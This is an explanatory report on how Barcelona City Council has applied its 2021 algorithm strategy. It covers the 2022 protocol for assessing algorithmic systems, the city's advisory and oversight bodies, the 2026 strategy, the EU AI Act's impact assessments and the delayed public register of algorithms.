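# How Barcelona City Council has applied its 2021 algorithm strategy

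## What the city promised in 2021 and who was to carry it out

In April 2021, Barcelona City Council (Ajuntament de Barcelona) adopted its "Municipal algorithms and data strategy for an ethical promotion of artificial intelligence". The strategy covers the use of algorithms and artificial intelligence (AI) in software that the city builds or buys to make policy, run its offices and serve residents. Companies that do not sell to the city get only advice, such as a recommendation to open up their algorithms. In December 2022 the council added a protocol for assessing algorithmic systems, which can be anything from a simple regression model to machine learning. In March 2026 it updated the whole policy with the *Estratègia per a l’adopció ètica, democràtica i sostenible de la intel·ligència artificial* (the 2026 strategy).

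The 2021 strategy grew out of a declaration on trustworthy and ethical technology, which the city's elected assembly approved unanimously in June 2020. The declaration committed the city to human supervision of automated decisions that affect people, and to a strategy on algorithms within months. Departments were already running pilots by then, such as cameras that estimated how full the beaches were during the pandemic. The strategy described the city's use of AI as still at an early stage and acknowledged that the city had no internal instrument to organise these efforts (Ajuntament de Barcelona, 2021). It also cited two failures elsewhere. In 2020 the British government graded school leavers by algorithm and marked down good students from weak schools, and a court in The Hague banned a Dutch system that predicted which benefit recipients would commit fraud.

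### A government measure with seven principles and twenty actions

The 2021 strategy is a government measure (*mesura de govern*), a statement of what the city's executive intends to do. Unlike an ordinance, it creates no binding rules that residents can invoke against a department that ignores it. The council called it the city's first regulatory framework for AI, which overstates its legal force. Five years later, the council was still planning to amend its ordinance on electronic administration to set out when the city may use AI, how humans must supervise it and what rights residents have.

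The strategy opens with seven principles: human oversight, technical robustness, privacy and data governance, transparency, diversity and equity, social and environmental commitment, and accountability with democratic control. They follow the 2019 guidelines for trustworthy AI from a European Commission expert group almost heading by heading. Most are too general to check, but some include specific promises. Under transparency, the council promised to open the code of algorithms it develops or applies in public policy, and to let people who deal with an AI system know that it is one and who is responsible for it. Under accountability, it promised audits before and after a system goes into use, public access to the evaluation reports, and quick redress for anyone a system harms.

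The document lists twenty numbered actions, but its summary box has only nineteen because it omits the first, a catalogue of the intelligent systems that the city already used. Many of the actions describe continuing activity, such as internal communication, staff training, debates and alliances with local firms and researchers, and it would be hard to show later that the city had failed to do them. The actions below each name a product or a body that an outsider can look for.

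| Action | What the council undertook in 2021 |
| --- | --- |
| 3. Register | A public register of present and future AI algorithms that affect municipal procedures and services, with a risk class, a clear explanation and a public contact point for each |
| 6. Assessment method | Internal methods and an instruction on approval, risk control and registration, to apply before or together with the approval of tender documents |
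| 9. Procurement clauses | Standard tender clauses that hold suppliers to the seven principles |
| 17. Observatory | An international observatory of urban AI, with the Barcelona think tank CIDOB |
| 18. Commission | An internal commission of managers from all departments |
| 19. Advisory body | A council of experts in AI, ethics and digital rights |
| 20. City pact | A participatory body of associations, companies, institutions and residents |

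Under the assessment method outlined in a technical annex, staff would rate each system with a self-assessment tool, on the principle that risk grows with a decision's effect on people. The annex classed health, transport, energy, asylum, justice, social security and employment services as high-risk sectors, and any system that captures biometric data as high-risk. But it noted that an error in an algorithm that allots hospital appointments is less serious than an error in one that detects disease. High-risk systems would need an algorithmic impact study at the tender stage and an audit at least every two years. The 2022 protocol shortened the audit interval to one year.

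The city council gave itself twelve months to get everything under way. If "under way" means a signed decree or an approved text, it was late with most of the planned bodies and procedures. The commission took fifteen months, the protocol twenty and the expert council twenty-three.

### The risk classes of the EU AI Act

The city wrote its strategy just before the European Commission published its draft AI law on 21 April 2021, and took the risk classes in its 2022 protocol from that draft. The final law, the EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), sorts systems by the risk they pose to people. It bans some practices, such as social scoring. High-risk systems, which include those that help decide who gets essential public services, are legal but subject to duties on data quality, documentation, human oversight and registration. For a third class, which includes chatbots, the main duty is to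 tell people they are dealing with AI. Everything else is largely free of new duties. Under the 2024 text, the bans apply from 2 February 2025, separate rules for general-purpose models from 2 August 2025, and most of the rest, including the rules for high-risk uses in public services, from 2 August 2026. The rules for high-risk systems inside regulated products follow in August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk duties, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as public services, so the August 2026 date may not be the one that binds Barcelona.

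### The bodies in charge

At first, a small promoting group was responsible for the work. It consisted of the city's commissioner for digital innovation, the municipal computing institute (then IMI, now BIT) and staff they chose. Under the 2021 strategy, this group was to approve intelligent systems that affect people, and the future commission was to validate the group's proposals.

Mayor Ada Colau created the Cross-departmental Commission with Ajuntament de Barcelona's *Decret d'Alcaldia S1/D/2022-298 de 15 de juliol* (2022). The third deputy mayor chairs it and the commissioner for digital innovation is vice-chair. Another 23 officials have seats, including the municipal manager, the heads of legal services and procurement, and the deputy chief of the city police. Outsiders can attend as non-voting observers. The commission steers the strategy, judges whether the city has carried out the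 strategy's actions, validates the AI systems that departments propose and settles disputes over algorithms in use. It must meet at least every six months and keep minutes, but the decree does not require it to publish them, which makes its work hard to follow. In the 2026 strategy, the council reports that the commission exists and needs a new membership, but mentions no meetings and no systems that the commission validated or rejected.

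Under the 2022 protocol, an AI Technical Office inside the technology institute makes an earlier decision, assigning each proposed system a risk class. It is unclear whether this office ever became a separate unit. In March 2026 Barcelona City Council still described an AI office at BIT as a new unit it would create, and the 2026 strategy does not describe an existing one. The council traced the plan to the 2021 strategy, where the nearest provision appears to be a technical secretariat at the institute. BIT staff may have been doing the job without a formal office, or the new office may have a wider remit.

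The expert body has the clearest founding documents. Colau set up the Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence, Ethics and Digital Rights by decree on 16 March 2023, and a week later named its members in Ajuntament de Barcelona's *Decret d'Alcaldia S1/D/2023-180 de 23 de març* (2023). Laia Bonet, then third deputy mayor, became chair, and Michael Donaldson, the commissioner for digital innovation, became vice-chair. The fifteen experts come mostly from Catalan universities and research centres, including three from the Polytechnic University of Catalonia, and cover law and philosophy as well as computing. The city describes them as independent, but the chair and vice-chair belong to the government that the council advises, and one of the experts, Marta Galceran-Vercher of CIDOB, also directs research at the observatory that the city supports.

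In 2021 the city council asked only for a body to assist and advise it. Barcelona City Council's *The AI Advisory Council starts life* lists broader functions for that body. Its experts are to write the impact studies on high-risk systems before the city develops them or puts them out to tender, and to assess the strategy's progress. They serve five-year terms, renewable once, and must meet at least twice a year.

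It is unclear whether the experts on the Advisory Council kept meeting after June 2023, when Jaume Collboni succeeded Colau as mayor. The change of mayor did not end their terms, which run to 2028, and two meetings a year would make seven or eight by the end of 2026. There is no known public record of a meeting after 2023. In January 2026, Barcelona City Council's page about the body listed its functions but no meetings, minutes or studies. The experts may still have met without publishing anything. In its 2026 strategy, the city writes in the present tense that the Advisory Council evaluates systems before they go into use, and plans to "redesign" it and extend its role to the whole life of a high-risk system. This could describe either a working body that is being given more to do or an idle one that needs reviving.

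Of the city's promises, the pact on technological humanism has left the least evidence. Technological humanism is the city's name for technology that serves people and reduces inequality. The pact was to bring companies, associations and residents into a standing forum. It is separate from the Pacte per Barcelona, a recovery agreement that the city signed with more than fifty social organisations in July 2020. The council does not include the technological humanism pact among its listed achievements for 2021 to 2023. It intends to rely on existing participation bodies in the coming years, so the pact in its original form looks abandoned, though the council has not said so.

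The Global Observatory of Urban AI, by contrast, has published work. CIDOB leads it, with support from Barcelona, Amsterdam, London, UN-Habitat and the Cities Coalition for Digital Rights, a network that Barcelona founded with Amsterdam and New York in 2018. Barcelona City Council's *Presentation of the Global Observatory on Artificial Intelligence* sets out a first work plan with three items: a report on the ethical governance of algorithms in cities, an online atlas of good practice and a report on facial recognition in public space. The atlas now exists and collects urban AI projects that fit six ethical principles. *IA urbana ètica a la pràctica* (Galceran-Vercher and Vidal D’oleo, 2024) reports, based on the atlas, that the cities that have adopted AI tools are often not the ones with policies to keep those tools ethical. The book also contains case studies of six cities, including Barcelona.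 But the observatory studies cities around the world and has no part in approving or checking what Barcelona's own departments use.

The Municipal Data Office also matters, although the 2022 protocol does not name it among its four governance bodies. It dates from the city's 2018 data strategy and is responsible for the management, quality, governance and use of data across the council and the public and private entities that provide its services. Any system that learns from municipal records therefore depends on data the office manages. Its only formal link to AI policy was its director's seat on the Cross-departmental Commission. The 2026 strategy also gives the office the task of coordinating the ethical use of data across all departments.

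### The 2026 strategy

Collboni announced the new strategy on 5 March 2025 at Talent Arena, a technology event. According to Barcelona City Council's *Barcelona advances in the development of a municipal Artificial Intelligence strategy* (2025), it would be in place "before the summer". The strategy itself is dated March 2026, some nine months after that deadline. The council says it updated the strategy because of the rise of generative AI, the passage of the EU AI Act and the lessons of the intervening years.

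The plan has six axes: ethical adoption inside the administration, personalised and proactive services, access to AI for residents, the local AI industry, sustainability, and democratic governance. These are divided into 21 objectives and 37 actions for 2026 to 2028. About half of the actions call for a further document, including five methodologies, a code of ethics for staff and a catalogue of residents' digital rights. The council also wants to begin, within the first weeks, an operational plan of AI projects in every area of the administration, from citizen helplines to licensing and social services.

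The budget is about 9.4 million euros: 2.4 million in 2026, 3.9 million in 2027 and 3.1 million in 2028. This is an improvement on the 2021 strategy, which has no budget chapter, but the council does not break the sum down by action. The average is roughly 250,000 euros per action, and the actions include a new technological architecture for the whole city administration.

The closing chapters give BIT the main role. Its manager will chair a new executive commission of directors from the departments involved, which will choose and rank the projects. The planned AI office will be part of BIT and coordinate the work. BIT will carry out most of the plan and also monitor and report on its progress. The indicators for that report did not yet exist in March 2026, because designing them is the last of the 37 actions. The council promises to publish them and to make the strategy's operational leadership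 answer to the city's elected assembly.

In the same document Ajuntament de Barcelona lists what it did under the old strategy between 2021 and 2023. There are nine items:

- the Cross-departmental Commission
- the Advisory Council
- the observatory and its atlas
- participation in a working group of European cities on a common standard for algorithm registers
- an inventory of possible uses and needs for AI in the city administration
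- spaces for debate on AI in public services
- the promotion of data as a public good
- alliances with the local AI sector
- international work on digital rights

Decrees and publications back up the first three items on the council's list. The last five repeat titles from the 2021 list of actions nearly word for word, mostly without a date, a number or a named result, so readers have to take the council's word for them. The register appears only in connection with the working group on a standard. The procurement clauses, the technical guide, the staff training plan and the catalogue of systems already in use are missing, though the clauses return as something for the city to approve in the new period. The council presents its list as highlights, so actions missing from it may still have been carried out. It gives its highest praise to the 2022 protocol, which it describes separately and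 calls a pioneering document in local government.

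## How the 2022 protocol assesses an algorithmic system

The city's governing board approved the protocol, *Definició de metodologies de treball i protocols per a la implementació* (Ajuntament de Barcelona, 2022), on 15 December 2022. It sets out what departments should do at each stage of a system's life, from the first idea to dismantling, and reserves most of the heavier safeguards for high-risk systems.

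To see how the steps fit together, suppose the city's housing department wants software that ranks applications for housing aid by urgency, so that staff can deal with the most urgent ones first.

### From the request to the impact study

Before buying anything, the department describes the need in a short request form, explains why an algorithm is the right answer and states whether it considered alternatives. It then sets out the system's purpose, scope, data, timetable and policy for use, any risk of error, bias or harm to particular communities, and the planned remedies. For example, the housing department might write that the tool would use income, household size, rent arrears and postcode, and that using postcodes could disadvantage some neighbourhoods. Departments are also supposed to define how outside experts will access the system once it is running, but the form has no field for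 this.

The AI Technical Office then has two weeks to write a report. In it, the office expands the department's description, studies the likely errors and harms, proposes remedies (including talks with the communities affected) and assigns one of four risk classes. If the risk is unacceptable, the city refuses the request. If it is limited or minimal, the department can start drafting the tender. The office would class a tool that ranks people for housing aid as high-risk, because it affects access to an essential public service.

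For a high-risk system, the office informs the Cross-departmental Commission and asks the Advisory Council for an algorithmic impact study. The city pays the experts who carry out the study, and they have at most three weeks, a limit the City Council set to avoid slowing down procurement. That is a tight deadline for outside academics on a body that is only required to meet twice a year. If everyone meets their deadlines, the housing department has its study five weeks after the office receives the form.

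The study has nine headings, which the experts can add to:

1. description, purpose, scope, policy and timetable of use
2. context of application
3. necessity and proportionality
4. parties involved
5. ethical review: values and the conflicts between them
6. impact on the fundamental rights of the people and communities affected
7. human supervision
8. possible risks and measures to reduce them
9. recommendations

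The city modelled its procedure on a 2018 framework by the AI Now Institute, a research centre in New York. Such studies have four aims: to let residents know which systems affect them, to build expertise inside public bodies, to open systems to outside reviewers, and to let residents respond and object. Barcelona's procedure does least for the last aim. It has no general public comment period, only an information phase for certain kinds of personal-data processing. The council also planned to publish the studies only for systems it went on to tender, so if the experts' objections persuaded the housing department to drop its tool, residents would probably never read those objections.

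The study is mandatory, but its recommendations are not binding. Suppose the experts recommend leaving out postcodes, because in a divided city a postcode can stand in for income or ethnic origin. The housing department still decides whether to go ahead and whether to include the recommendation in the tender documents, and it does not have to explain why it ignored the recommendation. The Cross-departmental Commission has a general power to validate the systems that departments propose, but the procedure does not require it to do so at any step. The main pressure on the department would therefore be publicity, since anyone could compare a published study with the tender.

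Sources differ on who writes the study. The protocol assigns it to the Advisory Council, but a page on the city's website, *Protocol for incorporating artificial intelligence into all municipal services*, assigns it to "an external consultant", a phrase repeated in CIDOB's *Barcelona approves an internal protocol to introduce AI into municipal services*. Galceran-Vercher and Vidal D'oleo name the Cross-departmental Commission in one row of a table and the Advisory Council in another. The protocol is the text the city approved, and six months later two city officials, Boet Serrano and Donaldson Carbón (2023), confirmed in *Dades, intel·ligència artificial i serveis públics* that the Advisory Council writes the study. The difference matters because a consultant depends on the client for the next contract, whereas the council's experts serve fixed terms.

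### The tender and the missing clauses

BIT, the technology institute, is to put standard clauses into the tender documents for every algorithmic system it buys. The clauses require the supplier to prepare its data by a sound method, remove demonstrable discriminatory bias where possible, and promptly warn the city about any it cannot remove. The supplier may use the city's data only to perform the contract. It gets no extra payment for the work the safeguards create, though it can raise its bid to cover that work.

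A high-risk system must also have no defects and deliver the result it was designed for. The council explains this condition more loosely, as fitness for the intended use. No supplier of the housing tool could meet the literal wording, because any ranking will put some applications in the wrong place.

The clauses also cover three kinds of transparency, which are compulsory for high-risk systems and apply to others as far as possible:

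- **Procedural transparency** is general information about the system: the assumptions behind it, the categories of data, the part that humans play, the risks and who took part in its development. The city is free to publish all of it.
- **Technical transparency** covers the source code, the specifications, the data used in development, the reasons for choosing the model and its parameters, and its performance. This information stays confidential. The city needs it for the yearly audit and must destroy it afterwards. A supplier that does not want to show it to the city can give it directly to the auditor.
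- **Explainability** concerns a single result: the main factors behind it, and the changes in the input data that would have led to a different one. The explanation is for the people affected and for appeals and court cases, so it is not confidential. But the contract can make an exception where an explanation is not technically feasible or not necessary.

An applicant with a low rank could thus learn that her income counted most against her and how much lower it would have had to be, unless the contract made an exception. She could not see the code. This is a retreat from the council's 2021 promise of open code, at least for software from outside suppliers. In June 2023, Boet Serrano and Donaldson Carbón were still asking whether residents should have access to the code or whether a description of a system's methods and training data was enough. They also thought that a city has the most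 power over a supplier during procurement, when it can demand access to the code in order to publish it.

That power depends on clauses that the city's procurement staff were still drafting in December 2022, on the model of Amsterdam's. Two years later, Galceran-Vercher and Vidal D'oleo listed them as planned but not fully in place. In March 2026 Ajuntament de Barcelona included their approval, along with a guide for staff who buy AI, as action 6 of its new strategy. It also wants a second set of clauses for contractors who use AI while doing other work for the city, which the 2022 protocol does not cover.

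The lack of approved contract clauses is the most serious gap in the procedure. The contract must set out the supplier's duties, the auditor's access to the code and the penalties, so the staff behind each tender have to write these terms themselves from the protocol's outline. For some systems they could borrow from the provincial council, Diputació de Barcelona. Its *Sistemes d'intel·ligència artificial de risc mínim o limitat* is a model clause for local authorities, which must identify and justify a system's risk level before they tender it. The clause applies only to minimal and limited risk, so it would not help with the housing tool.

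### Operation, audit and dismantling

The supplier of a high-risk system must draw up a risk-management strategy during development, carry it out and keep it up to date. The council suggests using the checklist in the European Commission expert group's 2019 guidelines. If the housing department buys a finished product, the supplier must prove it has already done this work.

Once the tool is running, an outside body audits it every year until the city retires it. BIT hires the auditor, whose findings go into a report. The auditor might find, for example, that the tool ranks applicants from one district below equally needy applicants from elsewhere. If the city concludes that the supplier has broken the contract, it sets a reasonable deadline for repairs and can impose the contract's penalties if the supplier misses it. The department and BIT must also report on the tool at meetings of the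 Advisory Council, where the experts can question them.

A yearly outside audit is a strong safeguard in principle, but the protocol's design has weaknesses. The institute that classifies the system and normally buys it also hires the auditor. The audit rules focus mostly on whether the supplier has kept to the contract, and much less on how the city uses the product. The council also expects audits to review a system's impact, but an auditor could still pass the housing tool even if staff followed its ranking without thinking. No outside body has to examine the finished tool before its first use, which falls short of the 2021 promise of an audit before use. The impact study comes too early to do this, because at that point there is no supplier and perhaps no software.

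It is also unclear which systems need an audit. The section on audits is marked as compulsory only for high-risk systems, but one sentence in it requires a yearly audit of every system the city tenders. The section on data quality, which applies to all risk classes, also relies on a yearly audit. The requirement is probably meant only for high-risk systems, since auditing a spam filter every year would make little sense.

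When the contract ends, the supplier destroys the personal data. After the city dismantles the system, the department writes a final report with BIT's help. There is no deadline for this report, which contains an updated impact study, indicators of the tool's technical and social performance, and lessons for later projects. The procedure requires no other update of the study, and the department writes this one instead of the experts. The report is meant for publication, but it is also supposed to include technical transparency information that the city must keep secret and destroy after each audit.

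### Which systems the protocol covers

According to its introduction, the 2022 protocol applies to "any" algorithmic system that the city promotes. A few pages later, the council writes that it does not apply generally, but is systematic only for high-risk systems, and that the governance bodies can choose whether to extend it to the others. Yet the request form and the risk report are compulsory for every class, and they have to be, because nobody knows a system's class until the office assigns one. The two statements are consistent if every system goes through the initial classification and only high-risk ones go through the rest, but the council did not state this.

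A footnote also limits "promotes" to systems that the city puts out to tender or tests in Barcelona Innova Lab, a programme in which companies try out products in the city before selling them. The footnote does not mention software that municipal staff build themselves or systems already running in December 2022. If the city's own programmers wrote the housing tool, the department could argue that the tool needed neither a study nor an audit.

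The protocol has looser requirements for pilots than for purchases. BIT Habitat, the city's urban innovation foundation, runs the Innova Lab with the technology institute and selects companies through an open call. For a high-risk pilot, the criteria "can" include an assessment by the Advisory Council, whereas this review is mandatory before a tender. An agreement with the company, modelled on the same unfinished clauses, then sets out the safeguards. The looser requirements matter because AI commonly enters city services through pilots, and Boet Serrano and Donaldson Carbón advise other councils to begin with them. A pilot commits the city to less than a purchase does, but it can still film or sort residents.

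The council is inconsistent about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces from a distance. It bans the technology in publicly accessible spaces as an unacceptable risk, but also lists it as a high risk that is permissible with strict safeguards. It then describes police use in public spaces as prohibited "in principle", with exceptions for finding a missing child, preventing a terrorist attack or tracing a suspect in a serious crime. These exceptions conflict with the ban, even if the high-risk category is read as covering only non-public spaces. The AI Technical Office would have to refuse a police request under the unacceptable-risk category, but could send it to the experts under the high-risk one.

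### The impact study and Article 27 of the EU AI Act

Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires public bodies to assess the impact on fundamental rights before they use most high-risk systems, including those that help decide who gets public benefits. The main exception is systems used in critical infrastructure. Once the article applies, the housing tool would therefore need this assessment as well as Barcelona's own study.

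| | Barcelona's impact study | Article 27 assessment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Author | Advisory Council | The body that uses the system, here the city |
| Timing | Before the tender | Before first use |
| Explicit only here | Necessity and proportionality, conflicts of values, recommendations | Frequency of use, internal governance, complaint mechanisms |
| Update | After dismantling | Whenever a relevant element changes |
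| Recipients | The department, and the public through the register | The market surveillance authority, with a summary in an EU database |

Barcelona's study and the European assessment both cover the people affected, the risks and human supervision. But the city could not simply submit its study as the European assessment. Article 27 requires the city to take account of the information and instructions that come with the product, which are not available to the experts until the city has chosen a supplier. Barcelona's study has two advantages: outside experts write it, and they do so before the city has committed itself to a system. Neither procedure sets a level of harm at which the city must abandon the project.

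In 2022 the council undertook to adapt the protocol once the EU had passed the AI Act, which happened in June 2024. It had still not done so in March 2026, when it made the adaptation action 4 of its strategy. The revised protocol is to set out the city's duties as both a provider and a user of AI, add a procedure for the Article 27 assessment and require the city to enter high-risk systems in the EU database. Under action 7, the council plans to extend the Advisory Council's role to systems already in use. Under action 10, it plans to redesign the impact study and the audits. Teams from several disciplines would carry out the audits and also check whether the city had followed its own procedure in deciding to use a system, which would close one of the gaps in the 2022 rules. The audits would be "periodic", but the council does not say whether they would be yearly. It also does not say whether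 the redesigned study and the Article 27 assessment will become one document.

### Automated decisions and the planned ordinance

Separate rules apply when a computer completes an administrative act without direct staff involvement. The city's governing board adopted a decree on these automated acts on 22 June 2022, six months before the protocol. They take place entirely by electronic means within an administrative procedure and carry an electronic seal or verification code instead of an official's signature. The decree provides for identifying such acts and sets out how the city authorises them.

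The decree covers systems that operate without a person taking part, whereas the protocol assesses a system by how much harm it could do. A program that issues routine certificates could fall under the decree and still pose minimal risk. The housing tool would fall outside the decree as long as an official decided each application, even if that official nearly always followed the ranking.

The council considers that the decree and its own ordinance on electronic administration, last updated in 2018, fully apply to AI but do not sufficiently address the new risks. Under Action 5 of the 2026 strategy, it plans to amend the ordinance to add criteria for choosing suitable services and a procedure for approving automated acts that use AI. This could matter more to a rejected applicant than a better protocol, because residents could invoke the amended ordinance against the city.

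As of December 2026, there is no known public record that the council has completed any of actions 4, 5, 6, 7 and 10. They are not necessarily late, because the strategy runs until 2028. The city could also be using revised clauses or methods that it has not published. An amended ordinance would be harder to miss, since the elected assembly must approve it and the city must publish it.

### Outside views of the protocol

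Most published comment on the protocol comes from people with ties to the city. CIDOB, the city's partner in the urban AI observatory, calls the protocol pioneering because it combines procurement, the life cycle of a system, data protection and ethical standards in one document, which is also the council's reason. This is a narrow claim to be first, and several of the parts came from elsewhere, including Amsterdam's clauses and the Commission's risk classes. Galceran-Vercher, who sits on the Advisory Council, wrote a book with Vidal D'oleo that usefully identifies the clauses and the register as unfinished, but its Barcelona chapter lists the city's mechanisms without testing whether departments follow them. No independent evaluation of the protocol is publicly known.

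The protocol's own annex of lessons contains some of the most pointed criticism. In it, the council warns that the safeguards must not make procedures slower and more cumbersome, and that the rules need adjusting for products that already exist. The council also has yet to decide how to handle the proprietary systems of large companies, such as Google and OpenAI. Suppliers of that size may refuse Barcelona's terms on source code and audits, and the protocol has no instructions for departments if that happens.

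## The public register of algorithms

The public register was the part of the 2021 strategy that could help residents most, because it would let them look up the algorithms the city uses in decisions about them. As of December 2026, no live version is publicly known.

Ajuntament de Barcelona (2021) promised to explain why it had introduced an intelligent system into a public service, how the system reaches decisions, and what it can and cannot do. The planned catalogue of open tenders and systems already in use could have supplied the register's first entries.

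The register's promised scope has changed. In 2021 it was to cover AI algorithms that affect municipal procedures and services. On its website, Barcelona City Council promises access to "all the algorithms affecting people", which would include simple formulas that don't use AI. But in the city's protocol, *Definició de metodologies de treball i protocols* (Ajuntament de Barcelona, 2022), the register covers the systems that the city puts out to tender. Taken literally, this excludes both the city's in-house software and pilots in Barcelona Innova Lab, although other safeguards in the protocol do cover those pilots.

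### What the protocol says the city will publish

The protocol has a provisional list of contents, which the city can add to:

- basic facts about each system: its purpose and scope, the department behind it, who takes part in its decisions, the data, whether it uses machine learning, the policy and timetable for its use, the risks and how the city manages them, and the legal grounds for using any personal data
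- the Advisory Council's impact studies
- the standard clauses for buying trustworthy AI
- the reports of the algorithmic audits
- the final report on each system that the city has dismantled
- clear information on how to ask questions, report incidents, complain or make suggestions

The city must publish basic facts about algorithms in every risk class, so even a low-risk system such as a spam filter would have an entry in the register. It is also supposed to publish these facts before the tender, while residents can still object.

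The protocol is weak on rejected proposals. Under one rule, the city publishes impact studies only for systems it goes on to tender, which conflicts with an earlier passage that grants public access to the studies without that limit. Residents might still find the basic facts of a dropped proposal in the register. But the protocol does not specify when those facts go online, so a proposal that the AI Technical Office refused outright might leave no public record.

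The protocol is also ambiguous about audits. Audit reports appear in the list of contents, but the section on audits gives the city only a right to publish their conclusions. This right is probably meant to stop suppliers from objecting, and it does not oblige the city to publish an embarrassing audit. The council is firmer in its 2026 strategy, where it says it must make audit results public.

Systems that handle personal data must also go into the city's separate record of data-processing activities. That record is organised by use of personal data, so an outsider looking there for algorithms would have to guess which uses involve one.

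### The Eurocities standard

In January 2023, a month after the governing board approved the protocol, Barcelona, Rotterdam, Eindhoven, Mannheim, Bologna, Brussels and Sofia presented a common format for algorithm registers. They developed it through Eurocities, a network of European cities. The nine cities in the title of the network's press release, *Nine cities set standards for the transparent use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eurocities, 2023), apparently include Amsterdam and Helsinki. The format builds on the work of those two cities, which launched the first algorithm registers in September 2020, according to *Standard launched to help cities open up about algorithms* (Wray, 2023).

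The standard is a data schema, a fixed set of fields that a city fills in for each algorithm. The fields include the system's purpose, the department responsible, the risk category, the training data, any bias and the human oversight. Any city can use the standard for free. If several do, people can compare algorithms across cities as well as within one, as CIDOB's *Algorithmic Transparency Standard* points out.

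*Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026) describes the schema in more detail. It has separate compulsory fields for training data, from which a system learns, and source data, which the system processes when in use. A city must also describe how it monitors performance, how staff can intervene and how people can object. A field on bias in the data is optional. Each system is listed at one of seven life-cycle stages, from planned to retired.

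An entry for the housing tool might look like this. The content is invented and the field names are simplified.

| Field | Illustrative entry |
| --- | --- |
| Purpose | To rank applications for housing aid by urgency |
| Department | Housing |
| Stage | In use |
| Risk category | High: affects access to an essential public service |
| Legal basis | The rules of the aid scheme; a public task under data protection law |
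| Training data | 40,000 past applications, with the urgency that caseworkers gave to each |
| Source data | The applicant's income, household size and rent arrears |
| Bias in the data | Few past applicants lacked a fixed address, so staff assess such cases without the tool |
| Human oversight | An official decides every application and can depart from the ranking |
| Objections | Applicants can ask the housing office for a review by a second official |

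An applicant could learn from this entry that the tool imitates the judgement of past caseworkers and might therefore repeat their prejudices. The Dutch national standard, by contrast, has no separate field for training data. But Peljto and colleagues note that every field in the Eurocities standard is free text and that participation is voluntary. A city could write only "past applications" under training data. The schema also has no field for attaching more technical documentation. An applicant could not tell from the entry whether officials ever depart from the ranking.

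Barcelona City Council announced the standard in *A transparent and ethical municipal register for algorithms to improve public services*, a notice dated 19 January 2023. The council said the model would "come into operation in 2023" and that people would be able to consult the systems' training data, legal framework and human supervision. It may have meant that only the shared format, which could be downloaded with the notice, would come into operation that year. But a format without entries gives residents nothing to consult, and the headline referred to a municipal register.

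### The state of the register in 2026

The council's documents are the best evidence that the register never opened. In January 2026, the council still wrote on the strategy's web page that the strategy "provides for" a register. The page links to the Advisory Council, the urban AI observatory and the protocol, but not to a register. Two months later, in the 2026 strategy, the council wrote that the common standard "is to" let residents consult information about the systems.

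Outsiders have reached a similar view. AOC, a public consortium that provides digital services to Catalan public bodies, lists the registers of Helsinki and Amsterdam as implemented but Barcelona's only as a model, dated January 2023. In 2024 Galceran-Vercher and Vidal D'oleo also treated Barcelona's register as unfinished. The city might still have an internal list, or a partial one on its websites. But if it had a working public register, the council would probably have included it in its list of achievements, which mentions only the work on a standard.

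Under action 8 of the 2026 strategy, the council will update the register's design to cover each system's characteristics, capabilities and limitations, drawing on the results of the Eurocities group. Under action 9, it will publish the contents on its Transparency Portal, the city's main website for public information, in a form that residents can easily find and understand. The planned contents are nearly the same as in 2022. The council writes about "updating" the design and about information "collected" in the register, as if a register already existed. It may mean an internal register, or a design that it never put into practice.

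The council has not publicly explained the delay. It may have been waiting for European rules. In 2022 it called the list of contents preliminary, partly because the EU had not yet adopted its law on AI. But Amsterdam and Helsinki had opened their registers before the European Commission published its draft of that law. Getting information from suppliers may be a more practical obstacle. Under action 8, the council acknowledges that it needs enough up-to-date information about systems that other organisations designed or provided. The standard clauses that would oblige suppliers to provide this information were still awaiting approval in March 2026. Neither reason would have prevented the council from publishing the name, purpose and department of each system it uses.

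### Other lists that the city plans

The 2026 strategy also includes plans for an internal list of approved AI tools, which would not replace the public register. Under action 12, the council plans to set rules for how staff use AI, especially generative AI, in tasks such as drafting, translating and summarising. Staff could use only systems that the city had approved in advance and entered in a register of applications. The council does not promise to publish this internal register. Even if it did, residents would learn which tools staff may use, but not necessarily which systems affect decisions about them.

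Action 29 is for a different audience, other public administrations. The council wants a register of AI systems that these administrations can reuse, linked to similar directories such as the Spanish state's. It would describe what each system does, its licence and its state of development. It would presumably exclude software that Barcelona has no right to share.

The EU's database of high-risk systems could give residents more information once the duty to register applies. It will be public, except for a closed section on systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control. It will also omit many simpler tools. Peljto and colleagues report that the Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025 gave linear and logistic regression as examples of methods that are not AI. Barcelona's protocol expressly covers regression models, so a simple statistical formula that ranked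 applicants for housing aid could belong in the city's register but not in the European database. The city will lose this advantage if the council adopts the EU's definition of AI when it updates the design.

### What outsiders can check in a working register

Soizic Pénicaud and the Spanish group IA Ciudadana counted 34 public algorithm registers in the EU by 2025, in a survey that Peljto and colleagues cite. Barcelona's residents can consult one run by the Catalan government, but they have no comparable list of the city council's algorithms. According to AOC's *The Government promotes the transparència of algorithms*, the Catalan register gives priority to systems with a direct impact on people and their fundamental rights. It also includes deterministic algorithms, which follow fixed rules, if they significantly affect official decisions.

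AOC also recommends that each digital service have an understandable report on how its system works and how it can affect people, published on the service's home page and on the responsible body's transparency portal. Barcelona could do this one service at a time, without depending on a central register.

When public bodies publish little about their algorithms, outsiders have to compile lists themselves. In February 2024 m4Social, a digital innovation project run by Catalan social organisations, presented an inventory of AI in access to social rights. According to AOC (2024), it identified 12 systems that Catalan public bodies were using or developing, including three of AOC's own. Such an inventory is useful, but its compilers cannot require a city to disclose systems they don't know about.

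A working register does not fully solve this problem, because the body that runs it usually decides what goes in. In a 2022 critique discussed by Peljto and colleagues, Cath and Jansen found that Amsterdam and Helsinki had mostly registered uncontroversial systems and left out areas such as welfare fraud detection and predictive policing. Nieuwenhuizen found that more than half of Dutch municipalities had registered nothing, and that only 5% of the entries included a fundamental rights assessment. The city auditors of Rotterdam, one of Barcelona's partners in the standard, concluded in 2024 that it was unclear whom the city's register was for.

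More detailed entries also have limits. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) is a study of an unnamed Dutch city whose register listed 18 systems in use and two retired ones. It concentrates on Avola, a program that applies welfare law rules to help caseworkers decide who is eligible for benefits. Avola's fairly full entry described the data, the caseworkers' discretion, the relevant articles of law and the complaints procedure, and stated that the city had assessed the effects on data protection and fundamental rights.

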